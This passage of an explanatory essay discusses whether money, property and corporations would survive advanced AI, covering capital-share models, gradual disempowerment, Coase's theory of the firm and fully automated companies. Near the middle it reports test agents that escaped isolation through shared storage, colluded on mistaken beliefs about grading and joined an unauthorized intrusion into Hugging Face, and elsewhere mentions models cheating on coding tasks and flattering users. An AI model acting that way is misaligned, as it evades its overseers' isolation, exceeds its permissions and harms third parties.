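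Even a single planner would have to keep accounts. To decide whether a megawatt should go to a hospital or a chip factory, it must value electricity by what else that electricity could help produce, and those internal values function as prices. Money would survive as a unit of account inside a computer, but nobody would use it to pay or save, so its survival would not protect shareholders.

Shareholders could also lose out in an economy that kept ordinary prices. Ova argues that prices would persist but makes no claim about private ownership, since cooperatives, state firms and Lange's planning board could all use prices. The historical record against planning is also less conclusive than it looks. Ova counts the Soviet economy from 1929 to 1991 as the longest trial without market prices, but it is one case, its planners had nothing like modern AI, and Ova concedes that an observer in 1980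 could reasonably have thought it was succeeding.

### If capital can buy labor

L Rudolf L expects the owners of capital to gain from AGI because it would make talent easier to buy. At present, gifted people are rare, outsiders find them hard to recognize, and many care more about their work than about money. With AGI, a company that wanted a thousand copies of a brilliant researcher would need only enough chips to run them. The copies would work on whatever the company chose, so upstarts would lose their main advantage over the rich.

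A LessWrong reader objected that large companies often fail to beat upstarts even with far more money. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had its own chips and data centers, yet the reader judged that it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence about an economy where talent is scarce, but L Rudolf L's argument is about one where anyone with enough chips can copy talent.

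The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel say they think this was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, the return on them falls and hands become more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has fluctuated between 20% and 40%. In their account, robots that need no hands would stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of income would approach 100%.

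Trammell notes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that labor's share of income falls toward zero in every canonical model with sufficiently advanced automation. If machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income, much as non-Italians collectively earn more than Italians.

Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to show how unequal incomes could become. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, income inequality might settle at 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich would probably save more and have access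 to better investments, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep widening unless governments tax capital heavily around the world.

Such a tax would be hard to collect. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would need around a decade to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country. At a 100% return, it would need less than a year.

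Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, draws the opposite lesson from history, that owners of capital can lose their power when the economy changes. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics. They were in the best position to provide the enormous investment that industry needed, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Most of the growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and went to new owners. Investing across the whole economy wouldn't have been easy, because the most valuable new firms are often small, private and able to grow without much outside money.

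Beren also argues that the existing owners' share of wealth would shrink with each round of growth. If they captured 99% of the value in each round and newcomers got the rest, they would hold half of everything after 69 rounds. Beren thinks their actual share of new value is probably below half, and at exactly half, they would hold a thousandth after ten rounds. They could still grow much richer in absolute terms, but they would lose influence, a process that some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

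The newcomers Beren has in mind are AI agents that keep some of what they earn and reinvest it. Trammell and Patel imagine AIs that belong to investors. Today founders and early employees build new fortunes by getting large stakes in growing firms, so wealth doesn't all go to last century's investors. Trammell and Patel say this source of turnover disappears when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital". The two forecasts differ mainly on whether AIs will own property. Beren wants to prevent that by stopping the development of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

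### What holds ownership up

Shares are valuable only if someone will enforce the owner's rights. In January 2026, Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* argued against the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day be tradable for moons and galaxies. Property rights, Lermen wrote, are entries in government databases that governments or other powers have to back with force. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish were militarily stronger and took their gold. A chief executive who had secretly aligned a superintelligence to his own wishes would be unlikely to step down just because the board had the legal right to remove him. Even an AI that respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign away whatever they owned.

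Guive Assadi argues that AIs could have selfish reasons to respect human property. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi allowed that humans might do no work and live entirely on income from what they owned. Even then, Assadi argued, AIs with property of their own would want ownership to be secure, and taking humans' property might upset capital markets in general. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi points to the variety of societies that have relied on secure property, including Nordic countries whose social democratic parties once planned to abolish it.

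*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AIs upholding human property rights to a city of humans whose laws give most of the property to mice and require that it be used for the mice's benefit. According to the article, nobody could say when this arrangement would end, but the humans would predictably end up with nearly all the real power. Lermen similarly thinks AIs might uphold one another's property rights without respecting ours.

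Assadi's argument works if a seizure of human property would make AIs fear for their own. But owners may tolerate seizures from a group they consider separate, as European settlers in North America did when they took land from its inhabitants and went on enforcing deeds among themselves. Human and AI owners would be easy to tell apart. Human property would be safer if it were so mixed with AI property that no AI could seize it without damaging companies and loans on which other AIs depended.

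In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. Trammell and Patel do discuss whether people would keep enough power to protect their interests. Some economists think industrial workers won democracy because production needed them. If so, people would have little leverage once production no longer needs them. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which may stay widespread. They hope political institutions could turn that ability into a shared say over laws. This is a weak basis for expecting people's savings to be safe, particularly since they also note that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress.

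### Alexander's ways out

In early 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to L Rudolf L with *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. It lists reasons today's rich might not stay on top forever, starting with human extinction. In another scenario, well-aligned superintelligences rule like benevolent gods and level out inequalities, perhaps letting the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two. This would require AI companies to tell each system to follow its own moral judgment. Alexander thinks that unlikely, because companies and governments would each rather have the AI obey them. Even a selfless company might want an off switch in case it had misjudged the AI.

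He finds government action more likely. Voters who tolerate fortunes while capitalism drives growth may be less generous to immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and a high enough tax on wealth would eventually equalize it. This would require democratic governments to keep their power, either by controlling AI themselves or because rival AI owners hold one another in check. Property would still exist, but it would no longer let a few families keep increasing their share of wealth.

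In other scenarios on the list, ownership survives but matters less. There may be little to buy except prestige goods such as land on Earth, or people may move into virtual worlds where a basic income pays for any surroundings they like. Thrift could also matter more than starting wealth. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold annually, a person who invested half would have $25 million a year later. Alexander calls these scenarios weird and unprovable, and claims only that together they make the prediction of permanent rule by the rich less compelling.

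A year later, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he called capture by a few owners a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance. Even in that case, he joked, the worst outcome is owning a terraformed moon, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. A LessWrong reader objected that this depends too much on the rich staying generous to distant strangers through enormous cultural change.

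Alexander made a more serious case for continuity in a comment under Lermen's post. He granted that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. But companies currently train their models to serve users, obey the law and defer to some corporate authority, as a good remote employee would. If that kind of alignment succeeds, he sees little time to replace it before superintelligence arrives, so existing governments and businesses would carry on. They would keep money, partly because rich people favor the present order and partly because it is hard to organize a communist revolution during an AI transition.

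Several commenters disputed the first step. One wrote that models still cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed the rules companies set for them. Another noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, has a version in which people keep control of AI, but through a small Oversight Committee that seems to replace shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander answered that some committee members might be OpenAI's largest shareholders, and that the committee could keep money for the same reasons the powerful keep it now. If so, the value of shares would depend on what the committee chose to honor.

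## Why firms exist and how AI changes their size

Even if whoever holds power after a singularity honors money and property, corporations could still fade away, because people can own things and trade without forming companies, as self-employed plumbers do. Goertzel could therefore be wrong about money but still right about firms, depending on what firms are for.

### The cost of using a market

In his 1991 Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, the economist Ronald Coase described a puzzle that had bothered him as a student around 1931. His teacher held that competition and prices would do all the coordinating an economy needed, yet companies employed managers to coordinate. Lenin had said that the Russian economy would run as one big factory. Many Western economists thought this impossible, but the West had some very large factories, where managers gave orders instead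 of quoting prices.

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist because using a market is costly. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts, inspect the work and settle disputes. Economists now call the costs of doing this *transaction costs*. A restaurant owner could hold an auction every evening for somebody to wash the dishes, but hiring a dishwasher is easier because one contract replaces hundreds. Under that contract the employee agrees, for a wage, to follow the owner's orders within certain limits. This is most useful when buyers can't say in advance exactly what they will want. For example, the owner doesn't know on Monday whether Friday's rush will require more help at the sink or at the tables.

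Organizing work inside a firm saves these costs, but management gets harder with size, which was Coase's main explanation for why one firm doesn't do everything. Each extra transaction may cost more to organize, and managers with more to oversee are more likely to put people and machines to the wrong use. A firm therefore tends to grow until organizing one more transaction itself costs as much as making it on the market or organizing it in another firm.

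New technology can make firms larger or smaller. Coase expected the telephone to make them larger, since managers could direct distant branches more cheaply. But he added in a footnote that the telephone also makes it cheaper to deal with outsiders, and if that cost falls more than the cost of organizing work internally, firms will shrink. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also lower both costs.

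### A formula for the best size

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) turned Coase's question into a mathematical model. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. They distinguish two kinds of ability. *Competence* is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing. *Coordination* is whatever makes workers more productive together, such as clear communication, a grasp of shared norms, and a willingness to put the firm's goals ahead of their own. A worker can be a person or a copy of an AI system, and a firm's size, m, counts both.

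In their worked example, output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y ÷ (1+m)

Here L is the team's competence. The term with e is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The term (1+m)^y is the gain from building on colleagues' work, and y is the team's average coordination. Dividing by 1+m accounts for each worker having to spread their attention over more colleagues. When y is below 1, the lost attention outweighs the help from colleagues, and this net loss grows with the size of the firm.

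A small firm gains more from dividing up work than it loses this way, and a large firm loses more than it gains. The two effects balance at the best size:

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The best firm size does not depend on competence, so if every worker becomes twice as skilled, output doubles and the best size stays the same. When the level of coordination, y, is 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 workers. At that level, coders produce 5.0 units each in a firm of six, compared with 3.6 each working alone and 4.8 each in a firm of twelve. When y is 0.9, the best size rises to 16.5.

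| Average coordination, y | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, with competence of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 5.75 |

At y = 1, the formula divides by zero. Growth no longer carries a penalty, so a larger firm always does slightly better than a smaller one. When y is above 1, output per worker rises without limit as the firm grows.

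Testing workers one at a time would miss much of this. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The firm needs both skills, and its competence is an average that stays close to the weaker one, so a coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the team. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage *mosaic intelligence*.

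Coordinators, the third type of worker in the example, score 1 on each skill but 0.97 on coordination. Adding one to a team of six specialists raises the best size to seven. Coordinators earn 2.41 in such firms, more than three times what they could earn alone, even though they would score lowest on any test of coding or writing.

### Four kinds of AI

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The number of people is fixed, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI as it likes for 1 unit of money each. Firms sell into a *deep market*, where buyers will take any amount at the same price, and a *niche market*, where demand runs out. Imas and colleagues consider four kinds of AI.

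| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | at least the average for people working alone, but no better than the best person on each task | at least the human average, but below 1 | AI firms of about seven copies enter both markets, and all fourteen people keep working |
| Supercompetent AI | better than every person | no higher than 1 | AI firms produce far more but still have about seven copies |
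| Supercooperative AI | not better than the best person on every task | above 1 | one giant AI firm supplies the deep market, while human and mixed firms share the niche |
| Artificial superintelligence | better than every person | above 1 and better than every person | one giant AI firm supplies the deep market, while specialists and AI firms work in the niche |

Supercompetent AI causes great upheaval without making any firm large. Specialists' wages fall to 0.39, from 4.15 before AI and 2.90 under minimal AGI. Coordinators earn slightly more, 0.48, because they make increasingly capable AI copies more productive. Thousands of small firms still serve a large market. Supercooperative AI changes the structure of industry much more, even with quite modest skills.

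The model's "artificial superintelligence" is only slightly more capable than people, whereas Goertzel meant minds far beyond ours. In that column of the example, specialists keep their jobs because they accept wages low enough to compete with the cost of a copy of the AI. Imas and colleagues don't consider what happens to those jobs if the AI keeps improving.

### Why firms might shrink, jump and shrink again

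Better task skills don't change the best size of a given team, but they can change who is on it. Suppose the members of a human firm average 0.8 on coordination, which gives a best size of 7.75. The firm then replaces half its people with AI copies that score only 0.6 on coordination, because the copies are so skilled and cheap. The average falls to 0.7 and the best size to about 4.8 workers, fewer than three of them human. AI could therefore make firms smaller at first, with a few managers directing copies that work well individually but badly together.

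As the copies' coordination, y, approaches 1, the best firm size grows roughly tenfold each time the gap between y and 1 shrinks by 90%. If demand is large enough, one firm eventually supplies nearly everything.

Firms run by people could disappear before that point. In a variant of the example, the AI's coordination rises gradually from 0.80. At about 0.85, AI-only firms can undercut human-only firms, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. Imas and colleagues warn that an economy close to such a tipping point could reorganize after an improvement too small to appear on any benchmark. This is a problem for Goertzel's prevention claim, which requires companies to notice the danger in advance.

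The giant firm is less inevitable than it looks in the model, because the advantage of being large is tiny just above the threshold. By the example's formula, if y is 1.01, a very large firm gets only about 2% more from each copy than a rival a tenth of its size. A customer might pay 2% extra to have a second supplier for safety. If y is 1.1, the advantage is about 26%, and few rivals could survive that for long.

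Once the giant firm has satisfied demand, further progress reduces the number of copies it needs. Suppose buyers want a million units and each copy has a competence of 1. The formula gives a firm of about 58,000 copies if y is 1.1, but only about 10,700 if y is 1.3. Lower prices would raise sales somewhat, but demand has limits. The smaller firm is no less important, because it still supplies the whole market.

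### What the model assumes

Imas and colleagues admit that the formula in their example is a little "ad hoc", and the constant 1.75 was chosen to keep the arithmetic concrete. The best size of six is therefore no guide to the size of real companies, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people. The general model replaces the formula with broader conditions, but it still combines a team's communication, trust and incentives into a single effect on how output grows with size. It also includes only one type of AI at a time and assumes that anyone can rent any amount of it at a fixed price. That assumption about renting is plainly untrue in December 2026, when AI companies are competing for memory chips.

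For shareholders, the model's most important assumption is competition. Every firm breaks even, because an outsider can always propose to replace the whole industry on terms that leave consumers and workers no worse off. Even the giant's owners would make no exceptional profit from having the entire market. In reality, a company with a large lead in AI might keep rivals out and charge what it liked. The model shows which firms would produce the goods, but not how much their shares would be worth.

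The three researchers repeatedly say that their results are not forecasts. They describe supercooperativeness as a stylized mathematical property, and expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent what they call a "firm singularity". These obstacles would slow a giant firm's growth, but only regulation is clearly permanent, and governments would need to stay powerful enough to enforce it.

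### How well AI agents work together now

Imas and colleagues collect evidence that the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are well short of the threshold. Cemri and colleagues found in 2025 that systems made of several language models failed on 41% to 87% of benchmark tasks. The agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed work over, and checked results poorly. Kim and colleagues found the same year that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Groups without central coordination amplified errors by up to 17.2 times.

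Those failure rates come from older models, and AI has improved quickly since, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Ord (2026) estimated that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team multiplies its output by only about 1.4 to 1.6. This power is y in the worked example, where Ord's range would imply a best AI-only team of two to five copies. Imas and colleagues caution that such estimates understate the value of teams because they ignore the benefit of finishing sooner.

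OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open problems in mathematics, but its researchers still find it hard to get them to divide up the work. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. He gave most of the credit to single agents that could work for a long time.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents can cooperate even when nobody wants them to. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the testers were grading them, and 700 of them joined an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a coordination failure because the agents didn't do their assigned work, but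 the agents coordinated impressively in pursuit of the wrong goal. If poor alignment is what holds agents back, progress in making AI follow instructions might also make giant firms possible.

Data on companies fit the early stage of the model, in which firms shrink. Kim and Koning (2026) found that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. They also have flatter hierarchies, with smaller shares of managers and entry-level staff. Their smaller size would fit equally well with another explanation, that AI makes it easier to buy services from outside.

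### When agents make markets cheaper

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that AI agents will soon make it very cheap to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them. In Coase's theory, firms exist because of the costs of these tasks, known as transaction costs.

A furniture company might employ a designer because finding and vetting a freelancer for every new chair would take weeks. An AI agent could ask a hundred freelancers for quotes at once, compare their past work and monitor the job. The company might then stop employing a designer and, for similar reasons, an accountant and delivery drivers. Eventually a customer's own agent might hire the designer, workshop and driver directly, with no furniture company involved.

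Agents are also far more patient than people. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 while carrying on many other negotiations.

Agents may also be better than people at trusting strangers. Hadfield and Koh explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that one agent might read another's source code and base its own behavior on it. In theory, this allows two agents to cooperate in a one-time deal where each would otherwise do better by cheating. People usually need a long relationship, a court or a common boss to do the same.

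Lower transaction costs don't guarantee better markets, however. If everyone's agent sends out hundreds of polished job applications, employers must spend more on screening and may choose worse candidates. Sellers may respond to clever shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues add that online platforms may restrict customers' outside agents and offer their own, which could steer customers toward the platform's preferred products. Business that moved from firms to these markets would then take place on a platform owned by a company.

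The law is another obstacle because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, AI agents have no equivalent of the registration that lets a company sue and be sued. A government could require every agent to have a registered person or company that is legally responsible for what it does. Or it could give agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize, as corporations have. The second option would replace large companies with many tiny ones, some of which might have no people in them.

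Many small sellers might also behave like one big one. Researchers have found that independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of this from German gas stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. If a single supplier provided the agents for a whole industry, it could sell ones that were good at colluding. Customers would then pay monopoly prices even if the industry nominally had hundreds of competitors.

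Shahidi and colleagues set superintelligence aside, so their title suggests a broader claim than they try to support. Their argument is strongest for the next few years, while agents are useful assistants and people still make most of the decisions.

### What revenue per employee measures

Anthropic is an extreme case of a large business with a small workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz went through its share prospectus on his blog, thezvi, and reported about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, and $35 billion of revenue over the previous twelve months, or more than $6.6 million per employee. Sales were growing so fast that this figure lags behind the more recent rate. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $12.7 million per employee when annualized. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had been only $4 billion in July 2025.

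The number of employees is a poor measure of the firm's size, though. A company that replaces its cleaners with a cleaning firm raises its revenue per employee, even if the same people clean the same floors. Anthropic buys its most important input, computing power, from other companies. It has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for computing power, whether or not it uses it. Its cloud agreements total around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or about $85 million per current employee.

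For this reason, Imas and colleagues want researchers to track what companies spend on running AI agents alongside what they pay their staff. No published figure shows how many AI copies do Anthropic's own work, and its total computing is a poor guide because much of it serves customers or trains new AI models. If that number is very large, Anthropic could already be a large firm in the model's sense.

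Even when transactions are cheap, Anthropic can't count on getting this much computing by the hour on an open market, so it commits to suppliers for years. Coase expected firms to form when buyers needed long-term services and couldn't specify the details in advance. Computing is easier to specify than labor, which may be why Anthropic can still buy it under contract. A company that found those contracts too restrictive would have a reason to grow by building its own data centers.

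### Which kind of progress would make firms matter less

If AI becomes more competent and nothing else changes, firms produce more with fewer people, and production still happens within firms. If copies of an AI learn to work together much better, firms grow. A few giants might then displace many existing companies, but corporations as a group would matter more than ever. Hadfield and Koh describe how firms could also grow across industries. When AI makes it cheap for one organization to maintain many different skills, an economy of specialists can quite suddenly become one in which a few firms do almost everything.

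Firms would matter less if AI cut the cost of dealing with outsiders faster than the cost of coordinating inside a firm. Agents with different owners would have to become better at finding one another, checking one another's work and making deals they could rely on. This seems the less likely outcome if AI improves across the board. An agent that can explain a task clearly to a stranger can explain it at least as clearly to a copy of itself, and the copy can work for the same firm. The strongest argument for markets is that copies of the same system tend to share its mistakes, which gives buyers a reason to go outside the firm.

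Corporations might survive even if market transactions cost very little. Coase's theory explains why managers direct work, but companies also own assets. If thousands of independent agents rented a data center by the minute, somebody would still have to own the building and the chips. Investors could do that through a company with limited liability, tradable shares and almost no staff, and they might be content for it to collect rent without organizing any work.

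Coase's theory suggests that corporations are partly a substitute for trade and money, so the three may not fade together as Goertzel expected. When work moves out of firms, the people and agents who do it have to pay one another, which increases trade and the use of money. When a giant firm absorbs its suppliers, instructions from managers or machines replace those payments. Cheaper transactions could therefore make corporations less important, and better coordination within firms could make money less important, but neither change would make both less important.

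## Firms that run without people

A giant automated firm that supplied a whole market would fit neither of Goertzel's claims, since it would not have stopped the singularity and would not fade away after it. *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* contrasts Goertzel's view with this third possibility, which appears in Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*. Corporations there become superintelligent systems that modify themselves, leave Earth for computers in space, and communicate through elaborate auctions.

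Goertzel found this "not wholly implausible" but expected trade to lose its importance as material scarcity ended. A reader named Patrick noted that the novel's characters trade new experiences, because immortal minds go stale without them. He added that only the minds left behind after others had transcended still traded this way, and wondered if Stross was mocking companies that live off copyright. On that reading, Stross was closer to Goertzel than the post suggested.

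Another reader, Vance Woodward, doubted that a corporation could ever become sentient, because it is only a legal device for allocating liabilities. But a company that owned the software making all its decisions could end up much as Stross described without becoming sentient.

### Alexander's battery company

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes how an ordinary company might come to run without people through a series of sensible decisions. His example makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes that technology improves people's lives, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants that profit as a means to something else.

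Alexander then removes the people in stages:

1. An algorithm designs the batteries and robots build them.
2. Software replaces the chief executive.
3. An investment fund controlled by an algorithm buys the shares.
4. The company stops selling to families and makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies.

The first two changes raise profits, so a board doing its job would approve them. Alexander thought investment would be automated next because software could undercut fund managers' high fees. If this happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies that supplied other algorithm-run companies. This economy could open mines, build roads and perhaps reach other planets. Its growth statistics would look healthy even though the growth might not benefit anyone.

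### Who buys, and who owns the last share

Alexander argues that companies don't need human customers because they can sell to each other. For example, one company could turn steel into mining robots, and another could use the robots to produce steel. Suppose a ton of steel makes one robot, and each robot produces three tons before it wears out. If the companies start with one robot and reinvest everything, they will have 59,049 robots after ten generations without selling anything to a person. Economists would count the robots as investment, which is part of demand, just as a family's shopping is.

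If a human owner took a tenth of the steel from every generation, there would be only 20,589 robots after ten generations. A loop that gives people less grows faster, so it would tend to win a competition for the same ore.

Alexander doubted that such loops would form, because the first companies could sell only to people. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on, which means every company serves some human demand, directly or indirectly. Nobody has a reason to finance a loop that benefits nobody, so one would have to start by accident. He mentioned two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. This was harmless because nobody has to pay an asking price. A steel loop would need land and ore, and its owners would probably notice that they were getting no dividends.

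Companies could also drift away from what people want. If a hundred layers of companies separate a shopper from a mine, and each layer passes on 99% of what the previous one wanted, only about 37% of what the shopper wanted reaches the mine. Prices limit this drift, since a supplier that makes the wrong thing loses the sale, but only if the buyer can tell it's wrong.

Alexander also suggested, though he wasn't sure, that humans are always the "stockholders of last resort". This is nearly true of income. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year, each owns 99% of the other, and people own the remaining 1% of each. If both companies pay out everything they receive, 1% of each round of dividends goes to people and the rest goes back to the companies, so people eventually receive the whole $200 million. They would get nothing if the companies owned each other completely or stopped paying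 dividends.

Chains of ownership don't have to end in a person. The Danish foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk has no owners. Alexander imagined a philanthropist setting up an automated charity to support mathematics, and thought that a charity with 0.1% of the money would have only 0.1% of the influence. But its share could grow, because people spend part of what their wealth earns and a charity could reinvest nearly all of it. If its fund grew at 7% a year and everyone else's wealth at 5%, it would own half of all wealth after about 366 years.

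Alexander didn't expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory and transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it. His scenario of firms running without people is more plausible if AI improves gradually enough for companies to adopt it one decision at a time.

### Copying a whole company

Alexander's battery company replaces each person with a machine that does the same job. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by Dwarkesh Patel with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that most people underestimate how much full automation will change firms because they think about how smart one AI will be. The larger advantage is that AI workers are software, so a company can copy and merge them.

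Google could copy an AI team that had worked well and put the copies on a thousand projects. It could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai sees filtered reports and can't follow every product, but the copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, all following the same strategy.

Merging would return what the copies learned to a central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar". The copies could write summaries for it, or engineers could edit its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone, so that it could simulate years of competition before making a decision. That is about two and a half times Anthropic's total annualized computing spending in the third quarter of 2026.

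Companies could then evolve much faster. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that corporations are made up of people, who can't be copied. An automated company could start a hundred copies of itself in different industries, keep the ones that made money, and copy those again. Of these accounts, this one comes closest to Stross's self-modifying corporations.

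Patel doesn't think one company would necessarily absorb the economy, since even a very good internal planner needs profits and losses to find out when it is wrong. Copies of one AI might have no conflicting interests, but shareholders would be in a weaker position because the AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know "roughly nothing". A reader of the essay raised the problem of demand again, noting that when a Google engineer loses their job, the companies that advertise on Google lose a customer. The steel loop shows that an economy can grow without such customers, but a company that depends on advertising can't.

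Patel was 25% sure that this roughly describes how such companies will work. The AI agents of 2026 still lose information when they hand over work, so perfect merging is still a guess about later systems.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) offers a reason why society might let firms run without people, even if no AI system plots against anyone. It argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them, and a government that impoverishes its citizens collects less tax. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, institutions that rely on machines will outcompete those that rely on people, and people will lose the leverage that being needed gave them.

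*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the argument that this could happen in several parts of society at once. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their role in decisions. AI-generated content changes the culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy with little democratic participation. The changes can reinforce one another, because a population without jobs has less power to resist laws that favor automation.

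Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their income. If AIs earn nothing, all the income from their work goes to the humans who own them. If AIs do earn wages, companies can keep adding copies until those wages barely cover the cost of computing, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson expects a few owners, executives and officials to become extremely powerful, but that would concentrate power among humans without giving it to machines.

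Davidson also asks why the people at the top would give up control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their systems, if honest, can warn them that they are losing power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

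However, someone can hold formal power without real power. British governments act in the name of a king who decides almost nothing. But kings lost their power partly through force, not just by delegating too much. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, which resembles a violent takeover more than the gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Davidson tried to construct a version of the argument in which even the owners lose, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. People come to accept that AIs will spend some resources on their own projects. Prudent owners keep their wealth for a while, but they start fewer AI companies than others, so their share of the economy shrinks. The scenario requires AI to stay somewhat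 misaligned for a long time, which Davidson doubts would happen, since millions of AIs would be working on alignment.

Jedlička objects that society in these scenarios slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition. The feedback in them always makes matters worse, whereas in history people have organized against technologies they feared. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. Goertzel thought that most people would go along with a singularity and corporations would resist it. If Jedlička is right, the public could be the one to resist.

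### What the law requires

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, still requires every director to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. Neither rule guarantees that a human makes the decisions. Directors have a legal duty of care, but one who approved everything an AI recommended might have to justify this in court only if something went wrong and somebody sued.

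Shareholders don't legally have to be human, since companies can own other companies. But Delaware law stops a company from voting its own shares, even through a subsidiary it controls. In the example of the two companies that own 99% of each other, neither could vote its shares in the other, so the people with the remaining 1% would elect both boards and could choose directors who would pay dividends.

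AI agents can't be sued, so anyone harmed by an automated company would have to sue the company itself. Because of limited liability, a company with few assets could do a lot of damage and pay for very little of it.

Alexander's hardest case is a ride-hailing program with no company behind it. It would take payment in Bitcoin and pay a bounty to anyone who supplied computing power to run it. The police could arrest the programmer, but Alexander thought they could stop the service only by arresting every driver and passenger. In practice, arresting a few might be enough to make the others give up. A program that dealt only with other programs would be much harder to stop.

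### Companies with almost no staff

The nearest thing to Alexander's battery company in 2026 is a small experiment by the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Skyfall bought three small digital businesses and put a network of AI agents called Steve in charge. By Skyfall's own figures, monthly revenue has risen 127.7% at one business and fallen 3% since the purchase at another, while the third is too new to assess. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

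During a routine website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the same task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its own rules and added an agent, in effect a manager, to settle such disputes.

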